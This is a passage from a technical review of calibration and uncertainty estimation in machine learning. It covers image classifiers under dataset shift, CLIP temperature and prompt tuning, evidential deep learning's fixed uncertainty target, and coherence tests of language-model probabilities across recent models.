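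On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images, accuracy fell for all the networks. ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. The newer networks' ECE improved because they were underconfident on familiar images, and their accuracy fell more than their confidence on the shifted ones. For example, a network with 77% confidence and 86% accuracy on familiar images might have 73% confidence and 76% accuracy on shifted ones, which shrinks the gap from 9 points to 3.

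Correcting the underconfidence can worsen calibration under shift. On the most heavily corrupted images, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with a temperature fitted to clean images than with no temperature scaling.

The pattern also depended on the data. After fine-tuning on photographs of skin lesions, ConvNeXt and BEiT had higher ECE as corruption increased, as older networks did. Convolutional networks were also better calibrated than transformers on all four medical datasets, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues had found on ImageNet. An architecture's calibration advantage on web photographs may therefore not carry over to other images.

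The broadest recent evidence on real shifts comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models for eight tasks, with shifts such as a new hospital scanner, a different tissue stain or wildlife photographs from new locations. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. The researchers also compared model sizes separately and attributed the benefit to pretraining.

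This doesn't contradict the flat BiT results, because all the BiT networks were pretrained on at least a million images. The first round of pretraining may help much more than adding more data after that.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the images used for fitting the temperature reduced single models' calibration error under shift, though it often worsened calibration on familiar images. Adding textures didn't help ensembles. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned models, with a temperature fitted to each member before averaging.

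### How CLIP turns similarity into probability

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, can classify images without any training on the classes in question. This is called zero-shot classification. One network turns the image into a vector, and another does the same for a short text about each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and the probability of class k is

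p(k) = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where sₖ is the similarity between the image and the text for class k. The temperature τ is 0.01, a value learned in pretraining, according to *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026).

Suppose the similarities for three classes are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24. With τ = 0.01, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With τ = 1, they are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model. Their raw similarities give nearly uniform probabilities, so their confidence is far too low.

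CLIP's confidence also depends on which classes the user lists. Removing the second class would raise the first class's probability to 0.98, even though the image and its similarity to the text would stay the same.

### One temperature for many datasets

CLIP learns its temperature by matching images with captions, so it is not guaranteed to suit classification. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but not all such models are. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot versions of CLIP with 127 standard ImageNet classifiers. Calibration varied with the source and amount of training data, and versions trained on 80 million image-text pairs from the LAION collection were worse calibrated than the standard classifiers. Better filtering of the training data improved accuracy but not calibration.

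Most of this miscalibration is easy to correct. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) applied temperature scaling to 35 image-text models and to classifiers trained on ImageNet. They fitted the temperatures to ImageNet photographs and also tested the models on artworks and sketches. Average ECE fell to 0.05 for the image-text models but rose to 0.15 for the ImageNet classifiers.

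The same temperature worked surprisingly widely for the image-text models:

- **Other classes:** a temperature fitted to CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, also reduced ECE on ImageNet artworks and sketches.
- **Other prompts:** a temperature fitted with one wording of the class descriptions worked for other wordings too.
- **Few images:** 40 to 50 labelled images were nearly as good as the full set, even for tasks with 1,000 classes.
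- **Artificial images:** fitting the temperature to computer-generated pictures lowered average ECE on sketches from 0.17 to 0.07.

One possible reason is that zero-shot models weren't fitted specifically to ImageNet photographs, so sketches differ less from what they were trained on. The result doesn't extend to every large pretrained model, since it didn't hold for the satellite-image models in *Beyond Accuracy*.

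### What fine-tuning changes

Tu, Deng and Gedeon found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it more accurate but raised its calibration error on every test set. Temperature scaling corrected this increase for some fine-tuning methods but not others. Roschewitz and colleagues viewed fine-tuned models more favorably because they compared them with networks trained from scratch. A fine-tuned CLIP can be better calibrated than those networks but less well calibrated than the original CLIP.

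Prompt tuning is a lighter method. It leaves both networks unchanged and replaces words such as "a photo of a" with learned vectors, using a few labelled images from some "base" classes. Users can still add new classes by name. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, tested seven such methods on 11 datasets. The tuned models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. These are the ECEs for one method on ImageNet:

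| Model | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| After prompt tuning | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| After prompt tuning and temperature scaling | 0.019 | 0.039 |

In this case, temperature scaling made the model overconfident on the new classes because it raised confidence to suit the base classes. Tuning alone did no harm on the new classes.

The effect of prompt tuning on calibration varies between methods. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) found zero-shot CLIP almost perfectly calibrated on a dataset of car models. After tuning with one method, the model stayed calibrated on base classes but became overconfident on new ones. With another method, it became underconfident on base classes but stayed calibrated on new ones. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still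 treats both errors as open problems and changes the training objective to reduce them.

Adjusting the image network may be safer for calibration than tuning prompts. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) studies models that several parties train together without pooling their data. On CIFAR images, LoRA adapters had lower ECE than prompt tuning, and their ECE changed little across a wide range of temperatures.

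### Multimodal language models

Newer multimodal models answer questions about images in text, so their confidence can be measured either by the probability of the answer's tokens or by the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found that the two measures often disagree, and that changing the prompt was not enough to fix calibration. The models it examined include GPT-4o and several small open ones, all now old.

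One of the small models, Phi-3.5-Vision, shows how confidence can fail to follow accuracy:

| Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.88 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, the sum is its average confidence, which would be just under 90% on all three tests, even though it got less than half the answers right on the hardest.

When confidence barely changes, ECE mostly measures how hard the test is. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) tests GPT, Gemini and open models, and relies mainly on plots of accuracy against confidence because less accurate models tend to have larger gaps between the two. Developers can also train for calibration directly, as *VL-Calibration* (2026) does with Qwen3-VL models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. None of these studies establishes how calibration changes with size in current multimodal models.

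### Calibrated on average, wrong on a subset

A model can have a low ECE on shifted images without being less confident on the images it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident about each of 1,000 street photographs. It is right about 85% of the 900 taken by day and 35% of the 100 taken at night, or 800 in total. Its ECE is zero, even though the night photographs are easy to identify and it is much too confident about them. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it would change the confidence equally for both groups.

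Prompt-tuned CLIP has a gap of this kind, which Wang and colleagues could identify from the class names alone. The model tended to be more overconfident on new classes whose text vectors were further from those of the base classes. Lowering the confidence for distant classes improved calibration on new classes for all seven tuning methods. This works only because they knew which feature to look at. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a more general search for confident errors. It applies temperature scaling first, so that the errors it finds are not just a result of poor overall calibration.

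Tran and colleagues also scored how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its errors, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On ImageNet, the score rose only from 0.867 for their smallest vision model to 0.877 for the largest. On CIFAR-10, the largest model scored 0.892, lower than the 0.936 that both smaller models scored. Larger models make fewer errors, and those that remain may be harder to spot.

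## Why do some methods report uncertainty that more data never removes?

Some methods train a single network to output epistemic uncertainty along with its prediction. In the best-known family, evidential deep learning, most training objectives fix how much uncertainty the network reports on familiar inputs. The amount depends on a setting the developer chooses, so it is the same after a thousand training examples as after a million. The scores can still be useful for ranking inputs by uncertainty.

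### Evidence as a network's output

An ordinary classifier with K classes outputs K probabilities. An evidential classifier outputs K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet, a second-order distribution over the possible sets of class probabilities. If A is the total of the parameters, the probability of class k has

mean = αₖ/A  and  variance = mean × (1 − mean)/(A + 1)

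The Dirichlet parameters (9, 2, 1) and (900, 200, 100) both give the first class a mean probability of 0.75, but the standard deviation is 0.12 for the first set and 0.012 for the second. Users therefore read the sum of the parameters as the amount of evidence behind the prediction. This reading comes from counting examples. Someone who starts with a uniform distribution, where every parameter is 1, and then sees eight examples of the first class and one of the second ends up with (9, 2, 1).

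Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, trace evidential classifiers to belief theory and subjective logic, which require evidence to be non-negative. They found that the functions that keep the evidence non-negative create regions where it is zero, and that the network learns nothing from training examples that fall there. They blame this for the lower accuracy of many evidential classifiers.

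The training data contain labels but no Dirichlet parameters, so the loss has to compare a whole distribution Q with a single label y. A common choice is

loss = E[−log π(y)] + λ KL(Q ‖ uniform)

where π is a set of class probabilities drawn from Q. The expected log loss is lowest when Q puts all its mass on one point, so by itself it would train the network to claim complete certainty. The KL term, called the regularizer, penalizes Q for departing from the uniform distribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

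### A fair coin

Suppose the only thing to predict is a fair coin, the tosses so far are balanced, and λ is 0.1. These are the losses per toss, in nats, for three distributions centered on 0.5:

| Total of the parameters | Expected log loss | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (uniform) | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 12 | 0.737 | 0.056 | 0.793 |
| 10,002 | 0.693 | 0.388 | 1.081 |

The loss is lowest at a total of 12, and the number of tosses appears nowhere in the calculation. Bayesian updating minimizes almost the same loss, but it applies the penalty once to the whole dataset instead of once to every example. Per toss, this is the same as setting λ to 1/n, so the prior matters less and less as the data grow. The two approaches give these standard deviations for the coin's probability of heads:

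| Balanced tosses | Bayesian updating | Evidential objective with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.139 |

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that this happens for a wide class of evidential objectives. With the loss above and unlimited data, the best parameters at an input are

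αₖ = 1 + p(k)/λ

where p(k) is the true probability of class k. Setting λ to 0.1 therefore makes the network act as if it had seen ten examples of every input. Setting it to 0.0001, the default in their experiments, is like having seen 10,000. One setting overstates the uncertainty when data are plentiful, and the other understates it when data are scarce. (The conflictual loss has a similar flaw, because its fake examples multiply along with the real ones.)

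A strong penalty also distorts the prediction. For a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, the formula with λ = 0.1 gives parameters of 1.5 and 10.5. The mean probability of heads is then 12.5%, however many tosses the network is trained on.

For the coin, the developer could set λ to 1/n. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) consider lowering λ as the data grow, but object that someone outside the network would then be controlling its uncertainty. Real inputs add another difficulty, because n is the size of the whole dataset and only some of the examples are informative about any particular input.

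### What single labels cannot reveal

The fixed target comes from one family of losses, but any attempt to learn a second-order distribution from ordinary labels faces a more basic problem. Suppose one bag holds fair coins and another holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Someone draws coins from one of the bags, tossing each once and then putting it aside. Half the tosses come up heads with either bag, and the two records are statistically identical.

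The same is true of the losses. If a learner reports the distribution Q and the loss for outcome y is L(Q, y), the expected loss is

Σ p̄(y) L(Q, y)

where p̄(y) is the average probability of y over all the coins in the bag. The spread of the probabilities around that average has dropped out, so no choice of L can reward a narrow report for the bag of fair coins and a wide one for the bag of trick coins.

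Bengs and colleagues argue that labels are evidence about class probabilities because they are sampled from them. Learning a distribution over class probabilities in the same way would require samples of the probabilities themselves, but the true probabilities at any one input are constant. They conclude that learning such a distribution has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences the answer.

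Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether a different loss could make an honest report of epistemic uncertainty optimal, as log loss does for ordinary probabilities. Their theorem rules this out for two broad kinds of loss. As stated, the theorem is slightly too strong, because the Brier score of the mean prediction meets one set of its conditions and an honest report does minimize that score. But every other report with the same mean scores equally well, so the Brier score does not reward an honest report of the spread.

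The earlier paper's simulation supports its conclusion less strongly than its theory does. For a fair coin with λ = 0.1, the entropy of the reported distribution fell from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. The results also depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, the entropy was 6.53 bits both with 100 tosses and λ = 0.1 and with 10,000 tosses and λ = 10. One would expect these results if the program applied the penalty once per dataset, as Bayesian updating does, instead of once per toss, as in the paper's formula.

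Shen and colleagues also found errors in two of the paper's proofs, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero when it is minus infinity. As a result, the theorem that a small enough λ always leads to complete certainty fails. The broader conclusion still holds, because the exact formula shows that the reported distribution never narrows to a point for any fixed λ above zero.

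### Evidential regression

When the network predicts a number instead of a class, the data cannot even settle how to divide the uncertainty into its two parts. An evidential regression network outputs four values. The prediction is γ, the evidence about the mean is ν, and α and β describe the noise. Together they define a distribution over Gaussians, with

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1)  and  epistemic variance = β/[(α − 1)ν]

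Averaging over these Gaussians gives a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, whose squared width is β(1 + ν)/(αν). Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that ν and β affect the fit only through this width. With α = 2 and a width of 1, two of the possibilities are:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
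| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

Both rows make the same prediction for y, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The usual regularizer, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), penalizes evidence in proportion to the prediction error. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the network can keep lowering the loss by moving ν toward zero while adjusting β to keep the width of the predictive distribution the same.

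Yet these networks often report high uncertainty where data are missing. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 small networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with noise of standard deviation 3. Where a network was slow to fit the curve, its large early errors pushed ν down quickly. As the errors shrank, they pushed ν down less, so the early differences remained. They conclude that the reported epistemic uncertainty reflects how fast the network learned each part of the curve, and that only its relative values are meaningful. The networks also underestimated the noise, with estimates peaking at about 0.7 instead of 3.

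Uncertainty of this kind can fall with more data. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, a 2021 paper, describes 100 networks whose evidence, ν, was lower in a region where the data were sparse. Increasing the sample size quickly raised ν everywhere, and the predictions in the sparse region became accurate. This is the desired behavior, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. If ν reflects the speed of learning, more data may have raised it by helping the networks fit the curve sooner.

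### Retrained networks as a yardstick

Judging whether a reported uncertainty is the right size requires a reference. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose training an ordinary network repeatedly, each time on a fresh dataset of the same size. The distribution of its predictions at an input is the reference that an evidential network should reproduce. For a fair coin, the standard deviation of the share of heads across datasets falls from 0.16 with 10 tosses per dataset to 0.005 with 10,000.

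They tested this on artificial data with one input x, where the probability of a positive label was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and retrained the ordinary network 100 times for each size. Evidential networks without a regularizer were almost completely certain at every size. With the regularizer set to λ = 0.01, their intervals were wider but still did not match the reference, especially at values of x that the training data did not cover. Other values of λ, up to 0.5, came no closer overall.

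The formula from Shen and colleagues partly explains this. At λ = 0.01, the network's training target is a standard deviation of about 0.03 wherever the true probability is 0.9, whether there are 100 training examples or 1,000. Jürgens and colleagues describe the regularizer as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole.

Another version applies the log loss to Q's mean prediction, so every Dirichlet with the same mean has the same loss. In tests, networks trained on identical data from different random starts reported very different amounts of evidence. A regularizer greatly reduced this variation.

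Their theorem about regularized losses is weaker than these experiments. It shows that a mismatch occurs for some λ and some input, so a well-chosen λ might still work at one particular dataset size. Like any ensemble, the reference doesn't reflect errors that all the retrained networks share, and Jürgens and colleagues don't present it as the true epistemic uncertainty.

### Flat uncertainty, useful rankings

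Shen and colleagues looked for the same failure in image classifiers. They trained several kinds of evidential network on samples of different sizes and measured disagreement as mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose as the training set grew, but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with the training setting λ, although label noise does not depend on λ.

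Evidential networks have nonetheless done well at detecting unfamiliar images. Jürgens and colleagues argue that detection only requires unfamiliar inputs to get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones, even if the size of the scores is wrong. Shen and colleagues note that the evidential objective closely resembles that of an existing kind of detector, which trains a network to give large total outputs on familiar inputs and small ones elsewhere. In their tests on CIFAR-10, detection improved as λ got smaller, perhaps because a higher target for familiar images widens the gap between their outputs and those for other images.

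The table gives detection scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Guessing would score 0.5. Belief Matching uses the loss given earlier. NatPN uses an equivalent loss but bases its evidence on an estimate of how common an input's features are. The last two methods train one network to imitate many.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
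| NatPN | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.263 | 0.149 |
| Imitating an ensemble | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Imitating a bootstrap | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

Belief Matching ranks these images about as well as methods whose uncertainty has a clearer meaning, so the defense works here, but it works less well in general. NatPN scored far below guessing, and Belief Matching scored only 0.715 on house numbers when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100. A good ranking also doesn't help someone decide how much more data to collect, because that depends on the size of the uncertainty.

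### Putting the networks back

Changing the formula that turns a second-order distribution into a score would not solve the problem, because any such score will stay the same if the distribution doesn't change with the data. This includes the scores that *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives for many losses, so that users can match the score to their task.

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the use of a single set of weights. Their repair brings back uncertainty about the model:

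1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing 80% of it.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. Train one more network to output, for each input, a Dirichlet distribution that fits the 100 classifiers' predictions.

The final network learns from sets of probabilities instead of single labels, the kind of data Bengs and colleagues said was missing. Its reported uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew.

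The repaired estimate probably isn't quite the right size, because the subsets overlap so much. For a simple average, the standard deviation between random 80% subsets is only half the standard deviation between fresh datasets. After 10,000 coin tosses, this method would give about 0.0025 instead of 0.005. In real networks, random starting weights add some variation. The repair also takes 100 training runs, which removes much of the appeal of a single-network method.

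*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) gives the network an extra random input z and defines epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between z and the output. The paper proves that this uncertainty also goes to zero with unlimited data if the network can represent the truth and its parameters converge to the correct values. The proof doesn't show how large the uncertainty is with finite data. For unfamiliar inputs, the paper argues only that it can remain large.

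### Two labels for the same input

Ordinary data can reveal the spread after all if some inputs have more than one label. With the two bags of coins, it is enough to toss each coin twice. The two tosses match half the time for fair coins and every time for trick coins. For any bag in which heads and tails are equally common overall,

chance of a match = ½ + 2 × variance of the coins' probabilities

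An evidential network with a total of 12 has a variance of 0.019, which implies that 53.8% of pairs will match. If all the coins are fair, only 50% will match, and about 700 pairs are enough to detect the difference at two standard errors.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson et al., 2024) applies this idea to neural networks by training a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question. If the model already predicted the true probabilities, being given one answer would not improve its prediction of the other, because the two are drawn independently. Any improvement from being given the first answer therefore measures the model's epistemic uncertainty about the question.

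The pairs measure how much the true probabilities vary among all the inputs for which the model makes the same prediction, which is consistent with the argument that these probabilities are constant at any one input. As the model learns to distinguish these inputs, the variation within each group shrinks, and so does the uncertainty the model should report.

Two labels per input determine the mean and variance of the class probabilities, which are enough to specify a Dirichlet distribution over two classes. Distributions of other shapes require more labels, because k labels determine only the averages of the first k powers of the probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues have developed this many-label version, which they call higher-order calibration.

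The guarantee applies to groups of inputs like those with repeated labels, so it doesn't extend to unfamiliar inputs. Repeated labels are also rare, especially in running text.

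## Does a confident language model hold a precise belief?

A language model can assign 95% probability to an answer on very little evidence, and rewording the question can change that probability. Each prediction is a single set of probabilities, which are often well calibrated in pretrained models. But a model's answers to related questions are often inconsistent with any single probability distribution, so a confident answer is weak evidence of a settled belief.

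### Two coins

Suppose someone knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about the bias of another. If they treat every bias of the second coin as equally likely, they give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss of either coin. After each coin has landed heads ten times in a row, they still give 0.5 for the fair coin, but 11/12 for the other.

Both beliefs are precise credences, because a single probability represents each of them at every stage. They differ in how firmly the person holds them. Someone with an imprecise credence would instead hold a set of priors for the second coin. For example, the set could contain every prior that counts for as much as two earlier tosses, of which between 0.2 and 1.8 were heads:

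| Belief | Probability of heads, first toss | After ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unknown bias, uniform prior | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Unknown bias, set of priors | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.85 to 0.98 |

Precision is also different from confidence. The belief about the fair coin is precise and firm, but its entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes.

Whether people need more than one probability is an old dispute. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains that in Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, people act as if they had a single probability distribution, even when they don't know the true probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg answered in 1961 with thought experiments that suggest people are averse to unknown probabilities. When betting on the first toss, someone with the uniform prior would be indifferent between the coins, but someone with the range from 0.1 to 0.9 who judges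 each bet by its worst case would prefer the fair coin.

A single output of 0.5 doesn't distinguish any of these beliefs. The method of predicting pairs of answers from Johnson and colleagues can separate the first two by calculating a variance:

p(heads) × [p(heads after one head) − p(heads)]

This is zero for the fair coin. For the uniform prior it is 0.5 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, the variance of that prior. The method measures how firm a belief is, but it uses one number for each probability, so it can't show whether a range would represent the belief better.

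A language model ends in a softmax, which always returns exactly one probability distribution. The fact that the model outputs a single distribution is therefore no evidence that its beliefs are precise.

### Confidence without knowledge

Lowering the sampling temperature, which users can set, is one of several ways to reduce a model's predictive entropy without adding to its knowledge. As in temperature scaling, this makes the model more confident without changing which token it favors. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, suggest that if any temperature reflects what the model has learned, it is the one used in training, typically 1.

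Training on rewards can also make a model more confident without teaching it anything more about the question. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. Log loss is lowest when a model outputs those probabilities. If the model instead earns a point for each correct answer, its best policy is to answer A every time, which lowers its entropy from 0.611 nats to zero.

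Pooling the predictions of several models doesn't help if they have all learned the same mistake, because the pooled prediction will have low entropy too.

### Calibration before and after preference training

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They also trained models to predict whether their own answers would be right. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger models made these predictions better on unfamiliar kinds of question. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also found good calibration before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites the Kadavath paper and the GPT-4 report as evidence that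 post-training makes calibration significantly worse.

Those results mostly concern answers that fit in a single token. For open questions, the same answer can take many forms, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times at a temperature of 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with 70% confidence, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

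Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why pretraining should produce semantic calibration. If a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could lower its average loss by 0.023 nats per question by moving some probability away from its favored answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss, and they assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. Such an adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing one.

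Their tests mostly agree with this theory. In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but models trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained model and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one trained further by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

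Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics, where a model usually can't predict its answer before working it out. Pretrained models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a small plurality of the samples gave it.

Among pretrained models that answered directly, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, and even those with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model that is right on 30% of questions can therefore be as well calibrated as a large one that is right on 80%.

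Overconfidence remains a problem in reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which this training made models overconfident. Its own method improved both accuracy and calibration in two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *RL-ARC* (2026) warns that earlier methods of this kind still left models highly confident in wrong answers on unfamiliar tests, and that training directly for calibration often makes reasoning worse.

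When a model is asked to state its confidence, the confidence it states is often too high and depends on the form of the question. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an experiment in which asking GPT-4 for four possible answers with probabilities, instead of one, improved calibration on two sets of questions and worsened it on a third.

### Looking for missing knowledge

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect made-up answers. Suppose we ask a model 100 times who directed *Fight Club*. The semantic entropy is 0.20 nats if the model names David Fincher 95 times and one other director five times, and 1.08 nats if it names three directors 40, 35 and 25 times.

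Semantic entropy ignores differences in phrasing, but it can be high either because the model lacks knowledge or because the question has many good answers. A model asked to name any city in France should give varied answers however well it has learned French geography. Semantic entropy can also be zero when the model is wrong, because a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer 100 times.

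Ahdritz and colleagues tried to isolate missing knowledge by comparing a small model with a larger one. A small model may be unsure what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it doesn't know the answer, but after "Vänern is", it may be unsure because many words could come next. The researchers ran Llama models with 7 and 65 billion parameters on the same text and selected tokens the small model was uncertain about. They counted this uncertainty as epistemic if the large model was nearly certain about the token, and as resembling aleatoric uncertainty if the large model was about as uncertain.

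Ahdritz and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these labels from the small model's internal activations alone. The probes scored above 0.9 on new Wikipedia articles, where guessing would score 0.5, and above 0.8 on other material such as computer code. To rule out easy explanations, they compared tokens on which the small model had similar entropy and balanced the words that came just before them. The small model's activations therefore contain some information about which tokens a better model could predict.

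The labels are only as good as the large model, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. Anything neither model has learned is labeled as chance. The main test also left out tokens on which the large model was only somewhat more certain, which makes the task easier. The test starts from tokens on which the small model is uncertain, so it doesn't cover that model's confident mistakes.

Their other method needs no larger model at prediction time. It puts the prompt and one candidate answer into the context, then repeats the prompt. If the model didn't know the answer, it should tend to copy the candidate, so its entropy should fall, whereas it should stay uncertain if many answers were acceptable. This worked better than chance, but a model may also copy text because repetition is common in its training data, whether or not it knew the answer.

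### Do the probabilities fit together?

If a model had one precise probability for every claim, its answers to related questions should obey the rules of probability. Potash (2026) tested this on seven recent models in *Latent Coherence*. In a typical problem, the model reads about a news source's reports and past record, then estimates how likely a claim is. In separate conversations, it estimates how likely the source is to be careful, how likely the claim is if the source is careful, and how likely the claim is if the source is careless.

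Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the source of a claim is careful. It gives the claim a probability of 90% if the source is careful and 50% if not. These answers imply a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% for the claim. If the model's direct answer is 80%, the two differ by 0.34 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from contradictions that persist:

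| Model | Average gap | Variation with wording | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

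(The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few large contradictions can raise it above the average gap.)

The best models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, come close to coherence, with an average gap of less than two percentage points. The gap is three times as large for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model from the same company as Opus, which suggests that coherence improves with scale. But the companies don't train their small and large models identically, so size may not be the cause. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the differences, since the two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens.

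All seven models did well on synthetic problems that stated every probability and so required only calculation. The average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku when the claim had several linked parts and the problem described the evidence only in words. Six of the seven models had small gaps on a simpler fault-diagnosis task that also described the evidence only in words, so verbal evidence alone was not the main difficulty. Stating every probability didn't always help, since DeepSeek's persistent contradictions were larger on problems that did so.

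In every model, larger gaps between the two estimates went with larger errors. This is partly automatic, because two different estimates can't both be right, but it makes the gap useful as a sign of error when nobody knows the true answer.

Another test treats the stated probabilities as prices for bets. If the probabilities are incoherent, someone can choose a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on various stocks, in separate sessions. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor could buy a third of a bet on each separate range and sell a third of a bet on the combined range, for a guaranteed profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

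The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. By a standard result, this profit equals the smallest change that would make a model's probabilities coherent, measured on the probability that has to change most. On average, that change was about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for Mistral. The models' accuracy differed much less, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

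Coherence also depended on the prompt. A summary of past returns improved coherence, but a news headline made it significantly worse. Irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

Andrews and Sarkar gave the model the same instruction to act as a forecaster each time, so these results don't come from the model playing different roles in different conversations. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) questions whether a model's probabilities should agree across roles, and recommends testing each role separately.

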